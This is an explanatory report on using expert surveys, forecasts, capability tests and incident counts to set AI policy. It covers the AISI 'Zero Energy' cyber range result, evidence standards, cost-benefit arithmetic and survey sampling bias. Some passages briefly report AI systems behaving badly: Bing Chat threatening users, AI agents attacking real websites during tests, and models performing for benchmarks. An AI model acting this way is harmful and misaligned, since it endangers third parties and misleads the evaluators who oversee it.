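# Using expert surveys and risk indicators to inform AI policy

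## What surveys and indicators can say about AI risk

Governments that want to regulate advanced AI can assess its risks by surveying experts or the public, commissioning forecasts, testing what AI systems can do, counting past incidents, and building models that combine this evidence into an estimate. For some harms, such as fraud, the record of incidents is long enough to guide a rule almost by itself, but the gravest harms have little or no record, so officials must rely on judgement and indirect signs.

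Suppose an official is deciding whether developers should have to pass a security test before releasing their most capable models. The official wants to know how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The available evidence is a survey in which most experts call AI-assisted cyberattacks a serious threat, a laboratory result in which a model broke into a simulated company, a count of last year's reported attacks, and a forecast of how many to expect by 2028. None of them alone provides that information. The survey records the experts' beliefs, and the laboratory result describes one model under artificial conditions. The count includes only attacks that somebody noticed, reported and traced to AI, and the forecast is somebody's probability for future events.

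### Risk as probability and severity

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces almost the same wording to ISO/IEC Guide 51, a root document for many international product-safety standards. It also describes an older scheme by Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 broke a risk down into a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI risk continuously, adds a time horizon and reduces the whole to one number, the expected harm. If p(ω) is the probability that outcome ω happens within the period, and h(ω) is the size of the harm it would do, then

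R = Σ p(ω) × h(ω),

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

A single figure for expected deaths is convenient, but it leaves out a difference that matters for policy. In an invented example, one harm has a 10% chance each year of killing 100 people, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing 10 million. Both come to ten expected deaths a year. A government may still want to treat them very differently, because a country can recover from the smaller event but might not recover from the larger one. Officials should therefore see probability and severity separately, as in Kaplan and Garrick's scheme.

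The probability of a harm also depends on the period it covers. A constant 1% chance per year (again an invented figure) grows to nearly 10% over ten years and to more than half by 2100. Two experts who both give a harm a 10% chance hold very different views if one means "this century" and the other means "by 2030". Policymakers writing a rule that will be in force for five years need a probability for those five years.

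### Perceived risk, indicators and actual risk

Perceived risk is how likely and severe a group of people believes a harm to be. A risk indicator is an observable quantity, such as a test score or an incident count, that analysts take as a sign that a risk is rising or falling. Actual risk is how likely and severe the harm really is, which analysts can only estimate for rare or unprecedented harms. These three can diverge widely, as they do for AI-assisted cyberattack, in which criminals or states use AI to find weaknesses in software, write malicious code or run parts of an intrusion.

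A recent indicator comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the goal was administrative control of the network's research domain, and the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

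It is hard to judge from this test how well the models would perform in real attacks, because some of its conditions may overstate their abilities and others may understate them. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security team was watching the network, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. On the other hand, better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could all have improved the results, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK's cyber defence agency, warned against taking the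 test as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, but he still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments. That is a fair use of an indicator, since the result gives organisations good reason to make a new estimate of their risk but should not be used as the estimate itself.

Incident counts have a different weakness, which is that they can rise for reasons other than AI. Bengio and colleagues cite an industry figure that ransomware attacks on industrial organisations rose by 87% in a year. They place these attacks in the category of data and credential theft, and judge that AI's contribution to the growth in that category was limited and probably secondary to other factors. More generally, they note that a rising count can reflect AI assistance or simply better detection.

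Perceptions of risk can change even when the risk does not. The Jakarta Post reported that separate AI-assisted attacks had recently hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. People surveyed that week would probably have rated the danger higher than a month earlier, whether or not attacks had become more frequent. Bengio and colleagues include results from a World Economic Forum survey of 409 respondents in 57 countries about preparedness for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and observe that such perceptions vary widely between regions. Risk barometers, such as the AI Risk Barometer, record perceptions of this kind.

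AI models' test scores can rise while risk stays the same, if companies keep their safeguards on and defenders use the same models to find and patch weaknesses before attackers exploit them. Risk can also rise without any model passing a harder test, if attackers use AI only to launch many more attacks of a familiar kind.

### The risk that AI adds

Cyberattacks existed before AI, and a rule for AI developers can only affect the risk that AI adds. This marginal risk is the risk with AI minus the risk that would exist without it. If a country would suffer 200 serious intrusions a year without AI and suffers 260 with it (invented figures), the marginal risk is 60 intrusions a year, provided that all the intrusions are equally damaging.

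AI's effect on the number of attacks is hard to measure because nobody observes how many there would have been without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI and then estimates the "uplift", or improvement, from AI help. It divides uplift into a higher chance that an attack succeeds, a larger number of attacks, and the ability to attack larger and better-defended victims. A test such as Zero Energy is mainly relevant to the chance of success. AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

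Companies often choose a later baseline than a world without AI. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's plan for managing dangerous capabilities, which lets the company consider what a model adds to the tools already available, including other developers' open models. The choice of baseline can decide the result, because if every developer compares its new model only with the latest rival, each increase in risk may look small while the total increase over a world without AI keeps growing.

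### Early signs and late ones

A leading indicator changes before a harm happens, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. Capability tests are usually leading, because a model can break into a simulated network months before anyone uses a similar model against a real one. Incident counts are usually lagging. However, the same indicator can be lagging for one harm and leading for another. A count of small intrusions at electricity companies rises only after those intrusions happen, but it may be an early sign of a large blackout.

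A leading indicator gives officials time to act, but they can use that time only if they have some reason to think the harm will follow. Microsoft's plan calls for a deeper assessment whenever the company observes leading indicators of high-risk capabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* accepts that Microsoft links these indicators and its safeguards to an acceptable level of risk, but objects that the company has not based the link on a risk model. Without such a model, a company can tell that a test score has passed a threshold but not how much risk that implies.

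### Where counting works and where it stops

Fraud is common enough to count. Suppose a payment company handles 10 million transactions a year and finds that 5,000 of them, or 0.05%, are fraudulent. If the cases are independent, chance alone will rarely move next year's count by more than about 140 in either direction. A regulator can check whether the rate fell after a new rule took effect. The count has to be corrected for fraud that victims never report, and it doesn't show how much of the fraud involves AI. Bengio and colleagues found ample documentation of AI-generated scams but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Governments can reduce these data collection problems with effort and money.

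The record so far provides little evidence about the probability of a harm that has never happened. For example, in the four years since the release of ChatGPT, AI has not caused a catastrophe that killed more than a million people. If the probability of such a catastrophe were the same every year, call it p, the chance of four years without one would be (1 − p)⁴, which falls to 5% when p is about 53%. By the usual statistical standard, then, four years without a catastrophe rule out only annual probabilities above roughly one half. Ruling out annual probabilities above 1% would take about 300 such years. Even this calculation is generous, because models have grown stronger since 2022, and a year without a catastrophe under weak models is little evidence about the next year under strong ones.

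Analysts can make better estimates by splitting the harm into steps, some of which have a historical record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop on the subject, describes a method in which analysts take the baseline from historical data, then follow a planned procedure to ask experts how indicators such as test scores should change each part of the estimate. This reduces guesswork but cannot remove it.

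In such a procedure, each expert gives a subjective probability, a number for how strongly they believe that something will happen. A choice between bets can give this number a definite meaning. A person whose probability for an event is 10% should find it equally attractive to win a prize if the event happens or to win the same prize by drawing the only red ball from an urn of ten. Two well-informed people can give different subjective probabilities for the same event even if neither has made an arithmetic mistake.

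Forecasters' probabilities can be checked for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. About one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gives 10% should happen. Checking this takes many settled forecasts. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI expected that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, and it was wrong. A single miss does not show that a forecaster is poorly calibrated, since someone who says 90% should be wrong about one time in ten. Nobody can check calibration on catastrophes directly, because that would require many settled forecasts about catastrophes. A good record on questions about next year's models is encouraging, but those questions are different and easier.

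### The kinds of evidence

Policy fields differ in what they accept as evidence. Rishi Bommasani, lead author of a *Science* paper on evidence-based AI policy, said in an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025) that health policy may rest on the observed results of randomised trials, while economic policy may rest on forecasts. AI policy has to use both observation and prediction, often for the same decision.

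| Evidence | What it observes | What it leaves out | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | Beliefs of a defined group on a given date | Whether the beliefs are right; people outside the group | Within months; a major release or attack can shift answers at once |
| Structured expert elicitation | Probabilities from selected experts, with their reasons | Knowledge that no one on the panel has | Within months, as the models the experts had in mind fall behind |
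| Forecast | A probability for a stated event by a stated date | Events that nobody thought to ask about | With each piece of news, unless forecasters update it; it stays useful for scoring |
| Capability test | Performance on set tasks under known conditions | Intentions, defenders, safeguards, real surroundings | Often with the next model |
| Incident count | Harms that people noticed and reported | Unreported harms, and harms still to come | Slowly as history, quickly as a guide to the next year |
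| Risk model | Nothing directly; it combines other evidence | Scenarios and links that its builders did not include | Its structure slowly, its inputs as fast as their sources |

The last column deserves more attention than it usually gets. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Engadget reported that the National Cyber Security Centre now advises organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as outdated.

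### The International AI Safety Report

Officials rarely have time to read the research behind each row of the table. Nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley Park, England, commissioned the main intergovernmental synthesis of that research, the *International AI Safety Report*. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the report, and more than 100 experts contributed to the second edition.

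A team of over 30 writers drafts the text, and outside specialists read the early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to senior advisers, reviewers from industry and civil society, and an Expert Advisory Panel. According to Bengio's abstract, 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated one panel member. The panel gives only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy, and the text makes no specific policy recommendations. The writers are independent in that they have full discretion over the content, but they consider reviewers' comments, including those from AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

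The second edition covers "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable general-purpose systems, and includes forecasts made with the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the OECD. It also describes an "evidence dilemma", the choice between acting early on thin evidence and waiting while harm may spread. A United Nations panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published its *Preliminary Report* in July 2026. That report describes much the same problem and covers a wider range of topics, including human rights, culture and child safety.

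Syntheses also go out of date. The second edition, which draws on evidence published before December 2025, states that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, had completed a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company network, and by December two models had solved the far harder Zero Energy. Bengio's team had already begun publishing shorter Key Updates between editions because the field was moving too quickly for one report a year, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). Officials can rely on the synthesis for the state of the argument but should look up the latest test results separately.

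### The order of work

The official with the four documents would do best to set the standard of evidence that the rule requires before reading them, because afterwards it is tempting to set the standard wherever the results fall. The next step is to ask the right people well-worded questions and combine their answers without hiding their disagreements. Analysts can then check the forecasts against events, and measure what the models can do and what harm has already occurred. A risk model uses these measurements to estimate the probability and severity of harm over the period that the rule will cover. With that estimate and a clear view of its uncertainty, the official can decide whether the rule's benefits outweigh its drawbacks and when to review the evidence again.

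## Deciding how much evidence a policy needs

An official who sets the standard of evidence before reading the documents still has to decide how high to set it. If the standard is too low, the government will pass rules against harms that never occur, but if it is too high, harm may occur before the government acts. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma and warn that acting too early can also entrench measures that do not work.

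A Californian bill, SB 1047, raised the dilemma in practice. Its sponsors wanted to prevent the most advanced models from causing mass casualties and similar harms, which nobody had yet observed. Several of California's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that there was little scientific evidence for such harms. When Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The news outlet Transformer noticed a sudden rise in calls for "evidence-based policy" at about that time. Many came from people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Transformer took them to imply that lawmakers should not act on such risks until researchers knew more.

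### The case for a high standard

In the month of the veto, seventeen researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a short statement arguing that the evidence of a risk "should meet a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy", because major legislation can do more harm than good if lawmakers do not understand the risk. They did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be. They also wanted governments to act in the meantime, and asked for research into marginal risk, early-warning systems for dangerous capabilities, and a "blueprint" that would match possible future conditions to policy responses. With such a blueprint, people who disagree about how likely a large cyberattack is could still agree on what to do if signs of one appeared.

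Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), took a harder line that December in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (Casado, 2024). He argues that existing law already covers every computer system, including AI. Fraud, for example, is a crime whether or not the fraudster uses a chatbot. He therefore thinks a new rule is justified only where AI creates a danger that existing law cannot handle, as internet worms once did. Lawmakers who do not know what is new about a danger cannot know what to regulate, and they may make things worse. Casado's examples of failed policy include attempts to put backdoors into encryption, which he thinks might weaken security. He adds that earlier alarms proved false. Many people thought OpenAI's GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, yet companies have since run far stronger models for years with little effect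 on security threats. Meanwhile, AI was already helping to drive cars and diagnose patients, so a rule that slowed it down would also harm people.

This is a strong argument about how to design a rule, since a government that cannot say what AI adds to a risk will struggle to reduce it, but it is a weaker argument for waiting. Casado defines marginal risk as a new class of risk that requires a fundamental shift in policy, which is narrower than the usual meaning, the risk that AI adds. A tenfold rise in ordinary fraud would overwhelm the police but might not count under his definition. False alarms about GPT-2 are also poor evidence about much stronger models. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that AI agents attacked real business and government websites this year while developers were testing their hacking ability.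 Those attacks do not measure marginal risk, but they are real incidents, whereas in 2024 Casado could still claim that the discussion rested on hypotheticals alone.

Casado acknowledged his financial interest in the outcome at an event that Fortune (2024) covered: "I'm a venture capitalist, so clearly I've got a bias, right?" That interest is a reason to check his facts, but it does not refute his argument. *To Regulate AI Effectively, Focus on How It's Used*, published later by his firm, a16z, allows for new laws where existing ones fall short, provided that lawmakers clearly define the marginal risk.

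### Why the evidence may not arrive

The companies that a rule would affect hold much of the information needed to measure marginal risk. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this makes a high standard of evidence partly self-defeating. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an AI assistant for searching the web, which sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid putting hazards in writing, because an opposing lawyer can use an engineer's email about one in court. A government that will not require disclosure until it has evidence of danger could therefore wait indefinitely, because the companies holding that evidence don't have to disclose it.

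Casper and colleagues also describe biases in the research that does reach the public. Researchers study what they can measure. For example, they can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but subtler prejudices remain in its word associations and are harder to find. Researchers may also neglect harms that haven't happened before. Engineers neglected safety warnings before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart on its tenth launch in 1986, partly because its nine earlier missions had succeeded.

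Other biases come from who does the research. Most AI researchers live in a few countries and may overlook harms elsewhere, such as caste discrimination in India. The values stressed in 100 influential machine-learning papers from 2008 to 2019 were overwhelmingly about technical performance, with few mentions of users' rights or ethics. Most computer science professors have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken money from them. These facts show that researchers have motives and blind spots, but not how wrong any particular finding is. Some pressures also encourage researchers to overstate risks, since frightening results attract more press coverage than reassuring ones.

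The way research reaches government can add a further bias. US agencies invite written comments from the public when they develop rules. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law in such comments than other commenters did. An agency that relies on whoever writes in will therefore receive very uneven evidence.

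The tobacco industry is the standard example of delay. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recounts that strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s. Cigarette companies confirmed the harm in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The first US regulation, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". The large legal settlement with the states came only in 1998. The report does not claim that AI companies have the same motives, and Casper and colleagues caution against treating everyone who asks for evidence as a single group. But the history does show that an industry can use a reasonable-sounding demand for more research to put off regulation for decades.

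### Policies that produce evidence

To solve this, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they go about it. For example, banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring companies to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a good reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason not to postpone process rules, because these usually cost much less and can reduce the uncertainty.

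Casper and colleagues propose 15 measures of this kind. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and would require developers to register their most advanced systems. Developers would have to assess the risks of these systems, let independent assessors do the same, and report on security, computing power, shutdown procedures and effects after release. Regulators would see the full documents, the public would see redacted versions, and courts could compare companies' precautions. The list also includes labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and mandatory incident reporting. By Casper and colleagues' count in February 2025, the European Union had adopted nine of the measures fully and five in part, while the United Kingdom had adopted only one, its AI institute.

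Casper and colleagues called the 2024 statement's milestones unworkably vague and pointed out that five of its seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. In July 2025, the same seventeen researchers and three more, again led by Rishi Bommasani, published a paper in *Science*, and this time they listed such ties. They no longer asked for a high evidentiary standard. Bommasani told Stanford HAI that their main idea was that policy can speed up the production of evidence "to avoid being paralyzed by the lack of high-quality evidence". He acknowledged that people had used demands for evidence to obstruct regulation.

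The mechanisms in the *Science* paper overlap heavily with the list of 15. Under its proposals, governments would encourage developers to have outsiders test models before release, and the testers would publish their results along with the time and access they had. Companies would disclose more about how they reduce risks, and governments would monitor harms after release. A legal "safe harbor" would protect researchers who test models in good faith, since many companies' terms of service forbid the methods they need. The paper also recommends that governments help experts reach a scientific consensus and strengthen defences that are useful with or without AI, such as ordinary cybersecurity.

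Researchers have already documented several harms from AI: scams, non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations. They have only partial evidence for large effects on employment, AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control over AI systems. According to Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, some experts think these latter risks are decades away, while others think harm to whole societies could come within months.

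Officials can use this split to see where a rule can rest on observed harm and where it must rest partly on prediction. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues defend using prediction by arguing that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do great damage. That case is somewhat easier than AI, because physicists understand bombs far better than anyone understands advanced AI. The split needs frequent updating. Hacking, for example, has moved towards the documented group since 2025, and Mint's *How to stop doomscrolling about AI* mentions an apparently AI-aided attack that forced Britain's work and pensions ministry offline.

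### Where the sides part

The researchers on both sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests, since both want more disclosure, outside testing and incident reporting. Some of these measures may have political support. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, a commentary after the US elections of November 2026, the podcast host Rob Wiblin saw signs that very large majorities in Congress might back whistleblower protections and mandatory incident reporting.

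Casado and Casper et al. disagree about what should happen while the evidence is missing. Casado would rely on existing law and put the burden of proof on whoever wants a new rule. Casper et al. would immediately require developers to make disclosures. The 2024 statement did not settle this question, and the *Science* paper is closer to the position of Casper et al.

Researchers also disagree about whether anyone can sensibly estimate the probability of an unprecedented harm. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, who call such estimates for artificial general intelligence meaningless because no past data exist to calibrate them. Narayanan also co-wrote the 2024 statement and the *Science* paper. Nobody can check whether such probabilities are calibrated, but an official who refuses to give one must still decide whether to adopt a burdensome rule,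 and that decision implies a view on whether the harm is likely enough to justify the rule.

### What finding out is worth

A simple calculation shows how likely "likely enough" is. All its numbers are invented. Suppose the official's security test for new models would cost $1bn. Over the next ten years there is some probability p of a cyberattack that causes $100bn of damage, and the rule would remove 20% of that expected loss. The rule pays for itself if

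0.20 × p × $100bn > $1bn,

which means that p must be above 5%. The official does not need to know p exactly, only whether it is above or below this break-even point.

Now suppose the experts are split. Half the evidence points to a probability of 9% and half to 1%, and the official finds both equally credible. The average is 5%, so the rule appears to break even exactly, but its results would be very different in the two cases.

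| True probability | Net gain from adopting the rule | Net gain from no rule |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | $0.8bn | 0 |
| 1% | −$0.8bn | 0 |

If the official could learn the true probability before deciding, the government would adopt the rule in the 9% case, gaining $0.8bn, and do nothing in the 1% case. The two cases are equally likely, so the average gain is $0.4bn. Without the information, the average gain is zero whatever the official does. Learning the true probability is therefore worth up to $0.4bn. Economists call this amount the value of perfect information.

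Real studies are imperfect. One that identified the right case 80% of the time would be worth $0.24bn, and one that was right half the time would be worth nothing, because the official could do as well by tossing a coin. Information is also worthless if it cannot change the decision. If the experts were split between 1% and 3%, the rule would not be worth adopting at either probability, so the official should not pay for another study of the probability. A study of whether the rule removes 20% of the loss might be more useful, since the break-even probability would rise to 20% if the rule removed only 5%.

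Waiting for the study's answer reduces the value of finding out first. If the risk is the same every year and the study takes one year, the country loses a tenth of the rule's protection. That lost protection is worth $0.18bn in the 9% case and $0.09bn averaged over both cases, so the value of finding out first falls from $0.4bn to $0.31bn. After about four and a half years of waiting, the rule would no longer be worth adopting even in the 9% case, because too little of the ten-year period would remain to repay its cost.

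The same arithmetic supports Casper and colleagues' case for process rules. A hypothetical duty to report incidents might cost $10 million and prevent no attacks directly. Even after a year's delay, it would pay for itself if the reports pointed to the right case 60% of the time.

### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation uses expected losses, which don't show how severe the worst outcome would be, and it assumes that the government can still act after waiting. A study finished after an irreversible harm is too late to prevent it, and a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody able to use the findings. Delay can also make the rule harder to adopt. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues give the example of the early internet, whose designers built its protocols for a small community of people who trusted each other. In 1988 the Morris worm, a program written by a graduate student,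 spread to between 5% and 10% of all connected machines within a day. Many of the internet's weaknesses remained, however, and by the time it had become commercial they were too deeply built in to remove. In the worked example, waiting a year would have no net benefit if the delay raised the cost of the rule from $1bn to $1.62bn.

These sums also leave out who pays. Developers and their customers would bear most of the $1bn, while the damage from an attack would fall largely on hospitals, banks and other outsiders. Bengio and colleagues note that many AI harms fall on third parties and that legal liability for them remains unclear. A developer that expected to pay for only a tenth of the damage would find the same precautions worthwhile only if the probability was above 50%. So a company can honestly judge a precaution uneconomic even when it would benefit society as a whole.

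Finally, people disagree about what to count and how much it matters. There is no neutral way to put a dollar value on a life, privacy, or the public's trust in elections. Casado would count the benefits that a rule might delay, such as better medical diagnosis, as part of the rule's cost. If these added another $1bn, the break-even probability would double to 10%. These disagreements are about values, so a better survey of experts cannot settle them, and elected politicians should make these choices openly.

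### Matching the standard to the measure

The example suggests that the standard of evidence should depend on how costly a measure is and how easily the government can undo it. Suppose that the $1bn is a one-off cost that companies cannot recover, and that a study would reveal the true probability in a year. If w is the weight that the official gives to the 9% case, adopting the rule now brings an average gain of $(1.6w − 0.8) billion, and waiting for the study brings $0.62w billion. Waiting is better when w is below about 0.82, which corresponds to an overall probability of about 7.5%.

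Suppose instead that the rule costs $0.1bn a year and the government can repeal it at any time. The official should then adopt it as soon as the overall probability is above 5%, because if the study finds that the rule isn't justified, the government can repeal it after losing at most the first year's cost. The irreversible rule needs stronger evidence even though the harm is the same in both cases.

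By this reasoning, a plausible concern is enough for a government to require incident reports. A temporary security test before release needs a reasoned estimate that its benefits exceed its costs, and a permanent ban on a type of model needs much more evidence. The 2024 statement's phrase "highly committal" can be read this way, as can Casper and colleagues' distinction between substantive and process rules.

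Critics of regulation can reply that cheap rules lead to expensive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that if reports persuade lawmakers to go further, the evidence is serving its purpose. They are right in principle, but they give too little attention to how rules outlast their purpose. Agencies and consultants come to depend on them, and legislators rarely find time to repeal them. A rule is truly reversible only if somebody must act to keep it, for example if it expires after three years unless the legislature renews it.

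Process rules can also be more burdensome than they seem. Casper and colleagues argue that major developers have already promised many of the measures, so compliance should be easy for them. A smaller company may find it harder, and an independent assessment that delays a release by two months is a greater burden than paperwork. Many proposals try to spare small developers by covering only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, though Bommasani and colleagues objected in 2024 that no solid evidence supported the thresholds in use. Casper and colleagues concede that computing power is a poor proxy for risk. They consider the resulting errors tolerable when they lead only to some unnecessary paperwork, which is another case of a less burdensome measure needing less evidence.

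More evidence does not always help, because some of it can be misleading. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that oversight relies on benchmarks that fail to capture how models "perform for the test". Another problem, reported by Jefferson Public Radio, is that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. California has responded with standards for the organisations that would employ these evaluators. An official who trusts a misleading test can end up worse off than one who has no test, so policymakers should scrutinise the quality of the evidence a rule would produce.

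The most serious difficulty is with extreme harms. If the possible loss in the example were $100 trillion instead of $100bn, the rule would be worth its cost at any probability above 0.005%. No survey or test can distinguish a probability of 0.005% from one a tenth as large, so almost any story about the end of civilisation would seem to justify the rule and further rules after it. For harms of this size, officials should ask those who propose the rule for a probability, a description of how the harm would come about, in steps that specialists can examine, and evidence that the rule would interrupt at least one of those steps. Researchers can provide the description and the evidence without waiting for a catastrophe.

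## Choosing the experts and wording the questions

The security test in the worked example pays for itself if the chance of a $100bn cyberattack within ten years is above 5%. An official who wants experts to estimate that chance must decide whom to ask, how to reach them and how to word the question. Any of these choices can move the estimate across the 5% threshold.

The best-documented example is a series of surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the answers that 2,778 researchers gave in 2023. AI Impacts collected answers from 1,580 respondents for the next survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site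 Portfolio.

### Who counts as an expert

AI Impacts surveys people who have recently published at leading AI venues, such as the NeurIPS conference. They know how AI systems work and how quickly those systems have improved. Grace and colleagues point out that these researchers are not experts in forecasting and may know little about the non-technical factors that shape AI's future. For a cyberattack, those factors include how criminals pick their victims and how quickly a hospital can restore its records.

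AI Impacts' surveys probably include too few staff from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues from which it draws its names. These staff see models before the public does, and their views may well differ from those of other researchers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers and found academics more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth in AI's abilities. Company staff also have a stake in the answer. In a series of video interviews described in SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

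Safety specialists have studied how AI systems might escape human control or help people do harm, but many chose the field because they were already worried. Security officials know how attackers behave and how governments respond, though they may not follow the latest models. Respondents to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), for instance, included former US under secretaries and retired generals and admirals. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on forecasting questions, are practised at estimating probabilities, but most lack technical knowledge of AI, and they earned their records on questions that were settled within a few years.

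The choice of group can change the answer more than tenfold. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Karger and others in which superforecasters gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 2% among experts on nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts, and 4.75% among 15 specialists in threats to humanity's survival. A pooled figure from a mixed panel would depend heavily on how many people the organisers invited from each group, so they should publish each group's answers separately. For the cyberattack, the official could ask machine-learning researchers what models will be able to do, ask security officials how well defences will hold, and give both sets of answers to forecasters.

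### Finding people to ask

Organisers next need a list of the people in the group, but no complete list of AI researchers exists. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 165,226 authors' names from an online repository of research papers. They invited 99,516 of these authors, chosen at random, and analysed 4,260 responses. They still call the result a convenience sample. Their list left out anyone who had not posted a paper to the repository, and they wrote the survey only in English.

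For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people. Most were NeurIPS authors, but he also included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn contacts and the safety researchers from a fellowship in Cambridge. Such a sample can show how beliefs are related, but the percentage of respondents who hold each belief depends partly on whom he knew.

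Audiences at public events are easy to survey but unrepresentative. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how attendees at a Harvard University event on the subject answered a question adapted from AI Impacts. Their median probability of extinction or a similar disaster was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% among the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023. Self-selection cannot explain the whole gap, because the wording, answer format and date also differed, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are likely to worry about it more than most.

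### Why a larger sample may not help

Surveys can be wrong because they are small or because the wrong people answer. A small sample can differ by chance from the group it is drawn from. In the interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger, 20 of the 25 researchers named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. Even if the 25 had been a random sample, that 80% would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points. With 2,500 people, the margin would be less than two points.

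Selection bias arises when the people who answer a survey differ systematically from those who do not, and inviting more people in the same way does not reduce it. In an invented example, 20% of researchers expect a major cyberattack, and they are twice as likely as the others to answer a survey about it (20% of them answer, compared with 10% of the others). If the organisers invite 10,000 people, they receive 400 answers from those who expect an attack and 800 from those who do not, and report that 33% expect one. If they invite 100,000, they again report 33%. The margin of error falls from 2.7 points to 0.8, which makes the larger survey look more trustworthy, but its result is still 13 points too high.

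Respondents who copy one another cause a similar problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models AI Impacts' extinction question. Kauk warns that their answers are not independent judgements and probably repeat what is in the models' training data, including published polls of experts. Surveying another thousand models would mostly repeat the same information.

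### The people who do not answer

Only 15% of the researchers AI Impacts invited to its 2023 survey took part. Of the 1,321 who answered the most general extinction question, 47% gave a probability of at least 10%. If they were a random sample, the margin of error would be less than three points. But the share among all invited researchers could be anywhere from 7%, if no nonrespondents would have given such a high probability, to 92%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much the result depends on what we assume about nonrespondents.

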